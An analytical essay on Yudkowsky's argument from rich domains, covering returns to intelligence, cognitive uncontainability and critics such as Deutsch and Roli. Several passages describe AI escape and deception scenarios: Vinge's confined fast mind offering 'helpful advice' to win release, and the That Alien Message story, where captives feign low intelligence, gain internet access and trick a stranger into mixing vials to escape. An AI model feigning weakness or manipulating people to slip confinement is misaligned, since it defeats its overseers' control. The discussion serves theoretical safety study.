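# Rich domains and unforeseeable strategies as an argument for high returns to intelligence

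## The argument and where it came from

In the theory of artificial intelligence, the argument from rich domains concerns how much an agent gains by thinking better. Its proponents hold that most real situations contain more possible strategies than people can list or rule out, and that a more intelligent agent will find some of the ones people missed. If so, nobody can be very confident that greater intelligence stops helping near the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave the argument most of its present form between 2008 and 2015.

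Tic-tac-toe is the standard example of a setting where the argument fails. Yudkowsky points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because the human can play perfectly too. This is true of "logical" tic-tac-toe, Yudkowsky's term in *Logical game* for a game imagined as if its rules were the only laws of physics and the universe held nothing but a board and two players.

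A page on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe, lists some options for someone who wants to win a real chess match. He can pick a move that is likely to fool this particular opponent. He can annoy her, bribe her with candy or a promise to lose later games, drug her, switch the pieces while she looks away, pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that she seems to have cheated. Or he can get whatever he wanted from winning by some other route. These options come from the real-world setting more than from the game, so a real match of tic-tac-toe allows the same tricks. Yudkowsky's perfect player can do no better than a draw only as long as it cannot turn its own circuits into a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face.

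### Returns to intelligence

Returns to intelligence are how much better an agent achieves its goals when its thinking improves and its other resources stay the same. The phrase comes from economics, where the marginal return to land or labour is the extra output from one more unit. Returns diminish when each unit adds less than the one before. In logical tic-tac-toe against a competent opponent, returns to intelligence drop to zero once a player has learnt not to lose.

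There are several reasons to expect this of intelligence, each involving a different limit. One is that most tasks need more than thinking. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much. *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, by Kording and Marinescu, applies the same idea to a model of the economy in which an intelligence sector and a physical sector need each other. In the textbook version of such a model, output is Y = (aI^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where I is intelligence, P is physical capacity, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the two are poor substitutes, and if I grows without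 limit while P stays fixed, the term in I vanishes and output levels off at a fixed multiple of P.

Another possibility is that good ideas get harder to find. Yudkowsky (2013) sets out this case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as an "intelligence fizzle", though he does not believe it. For many problems in computer science, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computing. An agent that does w units of work then gains something like log(w), so ten times the thinking adds only one unit of gain. Feeding the gains back in hardly helps. Using base-10 logarithms, an agent that puts in a million units of thought gains 6. If it adds the 6 to its million and tries again, it gains 6.0000026. Yudkowsky imagines an artificial copy of the mathematician John von Neumann who does duller work than the original because the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of such copies who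 together accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, has a more radical view. He thinks of intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so increasing it is less like "making the tower taller" than like "making the ball rounder". In his view, thinking itself eventually has little room left for improvement.

The argument from rich domains is a reply to all of these. In the air force example, more pilots are useless without planes if the only way to win is to put pilots in planes, but a cleverer commander might find another way to win. To be confident that returns level off, we have to be confident about what could replace the missing input, or about how good the best possible strategy is. Proponents say we can be confident of this in logical tic-tac-toe, but not almost everywhere else. However, not knowing of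 a substitute for planes doesn't mean that one exists.

### The premises

The pieces of the argument lie scattered over several of Yudkowsky's writings. Put together, they run as follows.

1. Almost all real-world domains are rich: we cannot search out their best strategies, and the rules we know do not let us easily rule outcomes out.
2. In a rich domain, an agent more intelligent than we are finds options that we did not foresee.
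3. Some of these options are worth much more to the agent than the best ones we know of.
4. So we cannot put a low ceiling on what more intelligence buys.

Some of these claims are about our ignorance and others are about the world, and evidence for one kind is often poor evidence for the other.

The AI Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* defines richness explicitly relative to our own intelligence, so a domain that is rich for us might be poor for something smarter. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page from a now defunct website of explanatory articles, calls richness the key premise but counts a problem as rich if more computing power would still improve on the best current solution. That definition doesn't depend on who is looking at the problem. The two definitions can therefore disagree. Arbital gives the example of a problem whose solution is a high peak surrounded by flat ground,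 which no feasible amount of computing can reach. We cannot search such a space, and an advanced agent may do no better.

The Alignment Forum page that lists the chess tricks also tries to make "almost all" precise, and the precise version is about our ignorance. It concerns "cognitive uncontainability", meaning that we cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in our minds or predict sharply what it can do. The page proposes that we should assign each superintelligence at least a one-in-three probability of being uncontainable, provided its options are more complicated than those of a machine that only reports what can be proved in standard set theory. That probability is high enough to worry about, but it falls far short of showing that an uncontainable agent would achieve much.

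Premise 2 compares the agent's search with ours, so it is also about what we know. Surprise alone is a weak sign that an agent is more capable than we are. Yudkowsky notes that a program can surprise people by searching a part of the space that humans handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

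Premise 3 is a claim about the world. Our failure to list strategies far better than ours doesn't settle whether any are within the agent's reach. Yudkowsky does offer an argument from the second premise to the third. Unknown possibilities include terrible ones, such as a contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars, but a rational agent will pass over those and take the good ones. Uncertainty about what is out there should therefore raise our estimate of what a smarter agent gets. This seems right, but it gives only the direction of the effect, and premise 3 also depends on the size.

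The conclusion is only that we cannot put a low ceiling on returns to intelligence, and a low ceiling may still exist. Arbital's page gives the example of people in the tenth century trying to work out an upper limit on twentieth-century technology. They would presumably have failed, but they would have failed just as badly if technology had stalled in the year 1000, because they would have had the same gaps in their physics. The stronger conclusion that returns are high requires premise 3 to be an established fact and to keep holding as the agent gets smarter.

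### Origins

The worry about unforeseen strategies is older than the argument. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines might develop such strategies faster than their programmers could follow, and *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) opens with his warning. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any human at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still.

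Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The paper described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge thought that writers of careful science fiction had been the first to notice this limit on prediction. They felt "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not write convincingly about what minds greater than their own would do.

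Vinge also gave an early example of the kind of option that people fail to rule out. He described a person locked in a house who can exchange only a little data with masters outside, and who thinks a million times faster than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. Vinge called a human sort of mind run fast only "weak superhumanity". He doubted that speed was all that mattered, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. But he did not explain which settings give a more intelligent mind room to use its intelligence. His wall hardly applies to logical tic-tac-toe, where we can see the whole future.

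In a series of essays from 2008, Yudkowsky asks what we can still know about a mind whose moves we cannot predict. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he observes that he has no idea what the chess champion Garry Kasparov will play next, yet is confident that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict where you will end up without being able to predict a single turn. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, from 24 October 2008, he distinguishes the creative unpredictability of intelligence from the noise of a random number generator, in that an intelligent agent's surprises tend to further its goals.

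These examples are good, but they differ from the later argument because we already know that chess games can be won and that the airport can be reached by road. Yudkowsky is confident that Kasparov, a skilled player, will achieve something known to be possible. The later argument is about whether a smarter agent could do something that nobody has ever done, which may not be possible at all.

An earlier story, *That Alien Message*, which Yudkowsky published on 22 May 2008, supplies part of the missing piece. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, and astronomers record the changes. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary, the moral is that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but still very inefficiently in absolute terms. A huge team studying an interstellar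 transmission bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. The *Rich domain* page cites the story as its paradigm example. Because the story is fiction, it can illustrate a large gap above human performance but can't show that one exists.

The fullest statement of the argument is in the 2013 report, in a section called "Returns on Unknown Unknowns". The Arbital pages of 2015 supplied most of the vocabulary. *Cognitive uncontainability*, dated 1 July 2015, states that uncontainability depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board because she cannot imagine everything it might do there, but she can easily contain it in the wider world because she knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

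### What depends on it

If the argument is sound, it first affects what almost any capable agent would want. Arbital's *By Tag*, an index of the site's articles, summarises Yudkowsky's thesis that nearly any goal one could give an AI, whether diamonds, paperclips or human flourishing, implies rapid self-improvement as a subgoal. The thesis relies on high returns to intelligence. Suppose an agent that wants diamonds can spend its next hour either digging or getting smarter. It should put off digging, perhaps for a long time, if better thinking keeps turning up better ways to get diamonds, but in a world like logical tic-tac-toe it would soon do better to dig.

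Whether such an agent would also improve quickly is a separate question. Yudkowsky compares it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, whose behavior depended on k, the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The Chicago reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. For a self-improving AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. High returns in diamond mining would not guarantee a k above 1, because designing minds is one domain among many and progress in it could be unusually hard. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the case for runaway self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported well enough.

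The argument also affects how confidently anyone can put an upper limit on what advanced AI will be able to do. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* says that managing increasingly capable systems requires some idea of how capable they might ultimately become, and how quickly. A plan to confine an AI, for instance, usually depends on someone having thought of every way out. Yudkowsky considers any attempt to bound the real-world abilities of an agency smarter than oneself "unreliable in a fundamental sense", and prefers plans that don't require it. But the essay *The Power of Intelligence* objects that people often assume, without saying so, that a superintelligence's power is practically unbounded. Yudkowsky does not claim that anything is possible. He denies that unknown possibilities oblige us to be certain that a being marginally smarter than a human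 would take over the universe in five seconds, and he admits that he does not know what probabilities to give to lesser "impossibilities".

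## What makes a domain rich

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if it meets two conditions. Its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and we cannot easily show from the rules we know that some event will never happen or that no strategy reaches some goal. Both conditions come in degrees and are relative to our own intelligence.

### Large, irregular and hard to bound

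Size alone doesn't make a space hard to search. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Ten heaps of up to a thousand objects each allow about 10^30 positions, but a short binary calculation finds a winning move whenever one exists. Chess endings with seven pieces or fewer have fewer positions but are much harder to play perfectly. Computers have worked out perfect play for all the non-trivial ones, and one contains a forced mate that takes 549 moves (ignoring the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move). No human could find it, and chess programs make mistakes unless they look up the answer.

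The second condition is about bounds. In logical chess, a bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, and anyone who knows the rules can see this without examining any games. Some bounds take more ingenuity to prove. In Hex, two players place stones on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Draws are impossible and an extra stone never hurts. So if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy, which is a contradiction. The first player can therefore force a win, but Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) point out in *Checkers Is Solved* that nobody knows how to do it on large boards. Hex meets the first condition, yet we can prove from its rules which player wins with perfect play, the question that players care about most.

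Checkers shows how much a domain's richness depends on the observer. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and in 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues gave the first proof that it is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They worked backwards from the end of the game, computing the value of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten, to build a table of 39 trillion positions. Then they searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in the table. The forward search took only about 10^14 calculations, because proving that Black can draw requires just one good reply to each of White's moves.

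Checkers remained a rich game for people after the 2007 proof. The reporter Kenneth Chang wrote that the proof in essence reduces checkers to the level of tic-tac-toe. This is nearly right for a computer that has the proof, though the proof guarantees only a draw and may not show how to punish an opponent's mistake. It isn't right for people, since even Marion Tinsley, the best player in the game's history, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, sometimes made oversights that could have lost him the game.

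Yudkowsky's phrase "our own intelligence" leaves open whether that includes our computers. If it does, domains become less rich as hardware improves. The table of checkers positions with up to eight pieces took Schaeffer's team seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996, and in 2001 they could compute it in a month. A claim that a domain is rich should therefore specify the date and the equipment available to the observer.

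### From tic-tac-toe to the real world

Yudkowsky orders some examples by richness: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. For the logical games, we can at least count the positions.

| Logical game | Legal positions | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | Draw |
| Checkers | about 5 × 10^20 | Draw |
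| Othello | about 10^28 | Draw |
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10^44 | Unknown |
| Go | about 2.08 × 10^170 | Unknown |

The tic-tac-toe figure drops to 765 if we treat rotations and reflections as the same position. *Othello is Solved* (2023) reported the Othello result. The chess figure is an estimate by the computer scientist John Tromp. He explains in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44* (2025) that he built a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 arrangements that contains every legal position and drew two million at random. For each one, he and others looked for a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does. About 5.5 per cent were legal. By January 2016 he had an exact count for Go, a 171-digit number that a Go forum published in *Number of legal 19X19 positions computed* (2016).

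Yudkowsky ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go, although its board has thousands of positions and the Go board has 10^170. The number of board positions can't explain this ranking. A real game of tic-tac-toe also involves players, a table, a room and a power supply, which the rules don't describe.

Logical chess is the hard case because it meets the first condition, for both people and computers, yet Yudkowsky says it is not a rich domain. His reason is that nothing can happen in it that the rules do not allow.

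But complete rules don't always make bounds easy to find. Nobody knows whether White can force a win from the starting position in chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a way to find out by following every move and reply to the end of the game and then working backwards, but he estimated that this would mean comparing about 10^120 games. If the goal is a forced win for White, logical chess seems to meet the second condition as well as the first, and it should count as rich under a strict reading of the definition.

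Yudkowsky's verdict makes more sense if the second condition is about surprises from outside the rules. We have a complete account of what can happen in logical chess, though we don't know which of those things a perfect player could bring about. We have no such account for a real chess match. He seems to have recognized that chess was disputable, since he says that for an indisputably narrow domain we must generally resort to logical tic-tac-toe.

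Chess matters to the larger argument because computers now play it far better than any human, though Yudkowsky does not count it as a rich domain. Better thinking can therefore keep improving results well beyond the human level even in a domain that isn't rich. But a logical game limits what a player can gain, since even perfect play only wins games of chess.

### Why real problems are supposed to be rich

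According to Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, these domains are rich because most things in them interact with many other things. For example, a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon. If everything affects everything else, we never have a complete list of the factors that affect a real problem.

Taken literally, this argument counts even interactions too weak to use. A 100-gram pebble gives the Moon an acceleration of about 4.5 × 10^-29 metres per second squared, and throwing it ten metres higher changes that by about one part in twenty million. Yudkowsky concedes in his notes on the page that this influence doesn't seem usefully controllable, because he doesn't think an AI could isolate any effect of it. There must be a great many other interactions that we can safely ignore, so a domain is rich in a way that matters only if some of its interactions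 are strong and predictable enough for an agent to steer.

The list of ways to win a real chess match is a better example, because bribes and drugs certainly work on people. Its entries range from trying to cause a memory error in the opponent to building a smarter agent on the internet, which develops molecular nanotechnology and rearranges the universe to look as if the player had won. The list shows that the rules of chess don't limit what can happen at a real match. But a person wrote it, and nearly everything on it is an option that people already know about and that tournament organisers could guard against, so it is weak evidence for options that nobody can think of.

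The claim is also more cautious than the title suggests. Yudkowsky says that almost all real problems are rich "or could occupy rich domains so far as we know", and the second half is much easier to defend. He is writing about safety, where he thinks we should assume that something smarter than us may exploit the tiniest loophole in our reasoning. He wants designers to be slow to call any domain narrow, and to flag each place where their plans rely on a domain being narrow. This is a sensible rule for building a containment system, but it is less useful for estimating the returns to intelligence, since a domain that we call rich as a precaution may turn out to be narrow.

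He is similarly cautious in giving any superintelligence with more complicated options than a proof oracle's a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable. The oracle comes from a dialogue in which Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps asking how much safer that really is. They end with a machine that reports only whether a given statement is provable in set theory. If a simple program checks the proofs, the machine can't pass off an unprovable statement as proved. It can only find a proof or withhold one, so over twenty questions it has at most 2^20 possible patterns of answers, about a million.

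This is an attempt to make a domain narrow by design. According to the notes on Arbital's page, a central difficulty of such research is that we must also know we have succeeded. The count of a million covers only the official output, but the oracle would also be a physical machine, and Yudkowsky warns that every computer sits inside "the extremely complicated real world".

Yudkowsky stipulates the one-in-three figure. It is also much weaker than "almost all", since someone could accept it and still think that most superintelligences would probably be containable.

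### The model case

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky's model case of a rich domain, stars flicker in a pattern that transmits 4,194,304 bits over about a month and a half. The bits form a picture, and more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. From the first few, human physicists work out the laws of another universe, which has more dimensions than ours. Much later, they realise that tentacled aliens are running our universe as a simulation and trying to teach us the word "rock". The humans pretend to be less intelligent than they are, persuade the aliens to give them internet access, and learn more from the aliens' physics papers than the aliens had. They then persuade an unsuspecting stranger to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture produces tiny machines, which build better machines, and the humans escape the simulation.

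From the aliens' perspective, the domain in *That Alien Message* meets both conditions of richness. They couldn't search through the strategies open to the beings in their computer, and nothing they knew about their own world ruled out an escape through the mail. They also thought they had a bound, and their thinkers kept repeating that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given amount of data.

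Yudkowsky acknowledges a limit on how much can be inferred from data. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so 4,194,304 bits could in principle single out one of 2^4,194,304 equally likely hypotheses. He objects when people move from "this is bounded" to "the bound must be of a size I'm used to". A supernova's power output is also bounded, but a flame-retardant jumpsuit would not protect anyone from it. His objection seems right, and it applies well beyond the story, because a bound makes a domain poor only if the bound is low.

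No real machine could reach that limit, though, because it would have to go through every computable hypothesis, which takes unlimited computing power. It can close only part of the gap between Einstein and the ideal. The story also doesn't separate being smarter from having more time. The escape takes three alien days and half a billion human years, so the humans think about sixty billion times faster than their captors. The escape also depends on a stipulated fact, that the aliens' chemistry allows tiny machines. Without it, the same humans would have needed another plan, and there might not have been one.

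### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, who are unsympathetic to Yudkowsky's conclusions, make a separate argument from biology for something like richness. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) starts from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but it can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can power a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers or crack coconuts on its corners.

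They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance. Each use draws on only a few of the object's properties, and which ones matter depends on the agent's goals, what it can do, and what else is around. We also can't deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't let us deduce that it can crack open coconuts. The number of uses is indefinite, though it may be finite. This goes further than Yudkowsky's first condition. Chess has a search space too large for us to search fully, while on this view an engine block doesn't have a well-defined search space.

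The three then draw a conclusion that, if correct, would defeat the argument from rich domains as it applies to AI. They say an algorithm can only recombine a fixed stock of categories supplied by its designers. They compare this to a world of LEGO bricks, where the combinations may be endless but the bricks and their connections are given. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can do things with bricks that no list of connections includes. The three hold that organisms can improvise in this way but "algorithms cannot jury-rig", so machines will never find affordances that nobody built in.

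Roli and colleagues' test case is a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block. They accept that a program could deduce the answer if it had three pieces of knowledge: that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. But they say this wouldn't count as discovery, because someone must have programmed the knowledge in. A robot could learn all three by knocking things about, though, and they say that robots learn useful patterns from experience. They reply that the robot wouldn't know which properties to look for, couldn't tell whether it was making progress, and would succeed only by luck over an unknown length of time. The search may well be hard, but this doesn't show that it is impossible, and a crow that has never seen an engine block faces much the same difficulty.

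The idea of a fixed stock of categories is also ambiguous. If categories are concepts such as "paperweight", programs that learn can form new ones. If they are basic inputs and outputs, such as camera pixels and motor commands, the stock is fixed, but so is an animal's stock of nerve signals and muscle movements, and every use of an engine block is some sequence of these. Roli and colleagues say that a learning program's categories are "implicitly given" by its algorithm and training. In that sense, anything the program ever does was given in advance, so we can't infer from this what the program is unable to do.

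The argument also has a logical gap. An agent can find one use for an object even if nobody can list them all. To open a coconut, it can try things until something works, without representing the property that makes it work. Automated searches have already produced circuits that exploit physical effects the searches' designers never described to them, which would be impossible if the argument were correct.

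The first difference between organisms and algorithms listed in Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) is that organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals. Perhaps algorithms can't do this, but returns to intelligence concern how well an agent achieves its goals, wherever they came from, and the coconut robot already has a goal. Roli and colleagues also admit that it may be impossible to tell true agency from a sophisticated imitation by observation, in which case the imitation would open the coconut too.

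Without its conclusion about machines, the biological argument supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point that we can't list what an agent might do with the things around it. It also adds that affordances depend on the agent's body as well as its mind, which his talk of universal entanglement leaves out. An agent that can't lift a coconut can't use an engine block to crack one. A very intelligent machine with few ways to act may therefore face a much poorer domain than a person in the same room, unless, like the humans in the story, it can get someone else to act for it.

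## Why a smarter agent's options cannot be listed in advance

A chess player usually has about thirty legal moves, and a beginner can write them all down. But she can't tell which one a strong program will choose or what it is preparing several moves ahead. So an agent can surprise us even when we know every move open to it, and in a rich domain we don't know all the moves.

### Predicting Deep Blue

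Yudkowsky calls our inability to predict a smarter agent's exact moves "Vingean unpredictability", after Vernor Vinge. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it does by making the same moves. You can't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that Deep Blue's programmers also necessarily gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves when they built a player better than themselves.

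Yampolskiy presents unpredictability as an impossibility result, but the Deep Blue argument, though sound, shows only that a novice cannot predict every move. She can predict many of Deep Blue's moves, such as a recapture or the only legal reply to a check. Her wrong predictions only have to be frequent or serious enough to account for the difference in strength, and one per game may be enough.

A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that we could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Someone who checked one position a second without sleeping would need over 1,100 years to predict one move. The reader suspects that Deep Blue is only faster than we are, not more intelligent. Even if so, its speed makes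 it unpredictable to a person playing against a clock. Someone with a second Deep Blue could predict it, which is why Arbital adds the condition "without machine aid". Whether an agent is unpredictable depends on who is predicting, with what tools and in how much time.

The principle also applies only where perfect play is unachievable. In logical tic-tac-toe, you may fail to predict which of several equally good moves a perfect player will pick, but a wrong prediction doesn't worsen your result.

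### Surer of the outcome, less sure of the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore changes only his prediction of who will win, and the stronger he thinks Kasparov is, the surer he is that Kasparov will win.

One objection in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* is that coins behave in the same way but aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, but anyone can predict that about half of a thousand tosses will be heads. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* answers this well using a pinball machine. If you know the probability that the ball goes left or right at each point, you can calculate where it is likely to end up. But your probabilities for Kasparov's individual moves don't let you work out that he will win.

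Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. If you know nothing about chess and there are twenty legal moves, you might give each a 5 per cent chance. Your expectations about the next move are then the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't expect the same moves but different results, because it would see everything that followed from its beliefs about each move.

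You should also draw different conclusions from a surprising move depending on which player makes it. Suppose there are two reasonable moves, an obvious one and a strange one. You think the obvious move is equally likely to give its player a 50 or a 70 per cent chance of winning. The strange move probably gives only 30 per cent, but you think there is a one-in-ten chance that it contains a brilliant idea and gives 80. (For simplicity, these chances are the same whoever plays the rest of the game.) Deep Blue can identify the better move, so you expect it to play the strange one a tenth of the time. If it does, the brilliant idea must exist, and your estimate of its chances of winning rises from 62 per cent to 80. RandomBlue also plays the strange move a tenth of the time, but its choice is random and tells you nothing about the move's quality, so your estimate of its chances falls from 57.5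 per cent to 35.

This reasoning works only if you trust the player's judgment more than your own. If you suspect a bug in Deep Blue, a strange move might be a reason to expect a blunder. The gap between Deep Blue and RandomBlue also comes from the predictor's ignorance as well as from Deep Blue's skill. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* imagines a randomised player that uses Kasparov's own probabilities for what he would do in each position, and expects it to be extremely strong. If the predictor had solved chess, it would give every losing move a probability of zero whenever a better one existed, and the randomised player would also be perfect.

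Without knowing what the agent wants, we normally can't predict the outcome, but we can still learn something. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, and that their designer was highly intelligent, without knowing what the power was for.

### Smarter, different or better informed

Deep Blue is unpredictable to us because it is better at chess than we are. Other programs surprise us only because they search options that people rarely consider, and they may be less capable than we are overall. Lookup tables for chess endings, an extreme case, contain moves that no grandmaster would foresee but are useless in any other position. To tell which kind of agent we are facing, we have to look at its results across many tasks.

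In both cases, we could often recognise a good strategy if someone showed it to us. An amateur who would never have found Deep Blue's winning move may be able to check it by playing through the replies, because he knows the rules. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where we couldn't recognise the strategy even when shown it, because the agent relies on facts we don't have.

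His example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to run cool river water over surfaces near the house, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to him. To see why it works, he would have to know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, which lets an air conditioner release heat outdoors and absorb it from the room. He would also have to know that electricity can drive the compressor. Even if he drew the exact blueprint by accident, he would have no reason to prefer it to any other drawing.

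He would understand what the machine was good for once someone switched it on and he felt the cold air, so strong uncontainability is about what we can recognise in advance.

The air conditioner is a vivid example, but it mostly shows the effect of accumulated knowledge, not greater intelligence. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as we do, but we have nine more centuries of experiments, instruments and books. Returns to intelligence are gains from better thinking alone, so an agent that starts with our facts would still have to discover the ones we lack.

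People dispute how far it could do so by thinking. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* that knowledge has to come from exploring the world, at a rate the world limits. A clinical trial, for example, has to run its course. The physicist David Deutsch agrees with him. But people sometimes find new facts in old data. In the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated the position of an unseen planet, Neptune, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Other astronomers had the same observations and the same laws of motion. We don't know how many similar discoveries could be made from the data we already have.

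### How much we might be missing

One reason to expect strong uncontainability is that we understand some domains badly. Human psychology, for example, is complicated and has many unmapped pathways, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. Another reason is that people in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen what people in the twentieth would do, so it would be odd if we were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

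However, we know some domains very well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemical reactions precisely and can explain them by the behavior of atoms and electrons. So we can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, is weaker evidence that even the most capable agents cannot travel faster than light. If they could, it would be even harder to explain why nobody has arrived here.

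The historical argument seems weaker to me when it concerns new laws of physics, because we have tested the laws that govern everyday objects far more thoroughly than anyone in the tenth century had tested theirs. But most inventions don't need new laws. The physical laws that make air conditioners work held long before anyone built one, and today's well-tested laws surely have uses that nobody has found.

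Well-tested laws also tend to rule out a method more firmly than a goal. Chemical reagents can't turn lead into gold because they rearrange only electrons, and the two elements differ in their nuclei. A particle accelerator can change nuclei, so it can make gold from lead, though at enormous expense. An alchemist's rival could have been right that no method he knew of would work, but wrong to conclude that lead would never become gold.

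The Fermi paradox is little help with ordinary domains. Perhaps civilisations are rare, and even if they aren't, we can't infer from the lack of visible aliens how easily someone could talk a guard into opening a door.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch rejects the idea that a superior mind could have thoughts that we cannot. In *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that the human brain is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory. Its only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory, and we can increase both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

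The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aliens might understand things we never could, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any special hardware such a mind had would be a kind of computer, so we could build a device that sends the same signals and connect it to a brain.

Patel doubts that we can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what a mind can do in theory with how well it performs. Two Turing-complete computers can differ enormously in what they get done, because real machines have limited memory and speed. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that limited memory in effect limits which theories we can hold in mind. Another says that with unlimited paper and time, he could follow the steps of an enormous calculation without understanding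 the answer. He accepts that an augmented version of himself might come to understand anything, but that version couldn't necessarily explain it to him as he is now, just as he couldn't have explained group theory to himself in kindergarten.

I think these objections show that Deutsch's universality gives little practical help to a person facing a much faster mind. But the argument from rich domains can hold even if he is right, because strong uncontainability requires only that the agent know something we don't know yet. The eleventh-century householder could have learnt thermodynamics with a teacher and a few years, but he still wouldn't have recognised the sketch on the day he saw it. Deutsch's view would contradict the much stronger claim that there are ideas we could never understand.

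In the conversation that Walker hosted, Deutsch imagines asking people in 1900 what knowledge would be needed to produce as much electricity as we wanted in the year 2000. Nobody would have named the properties of the uranium atom, although physicists had just discovered radioactivity. Deutsch concludes that we can't tell in advance what kind of knowledge will solve a problem, so a machine that could think only along the lines its designers approved would eventually get stuck. Even experts who considered the right idea could dismiss it. Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, once judged it highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap.

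### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper's argument against historicism makes unforeseeable ideas look more ordinary. Historicism was his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history from scientific laws. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his 1957 outline of the argument. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we can't predict by rational or scientific methods how our knowledge will grow. He concluded that we can't predict the course of history, even with a scientific theory.

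The second step is the important one. Popper defended it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper accepted that his remark wasn't a proof, but he said he had one elsewhere, meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

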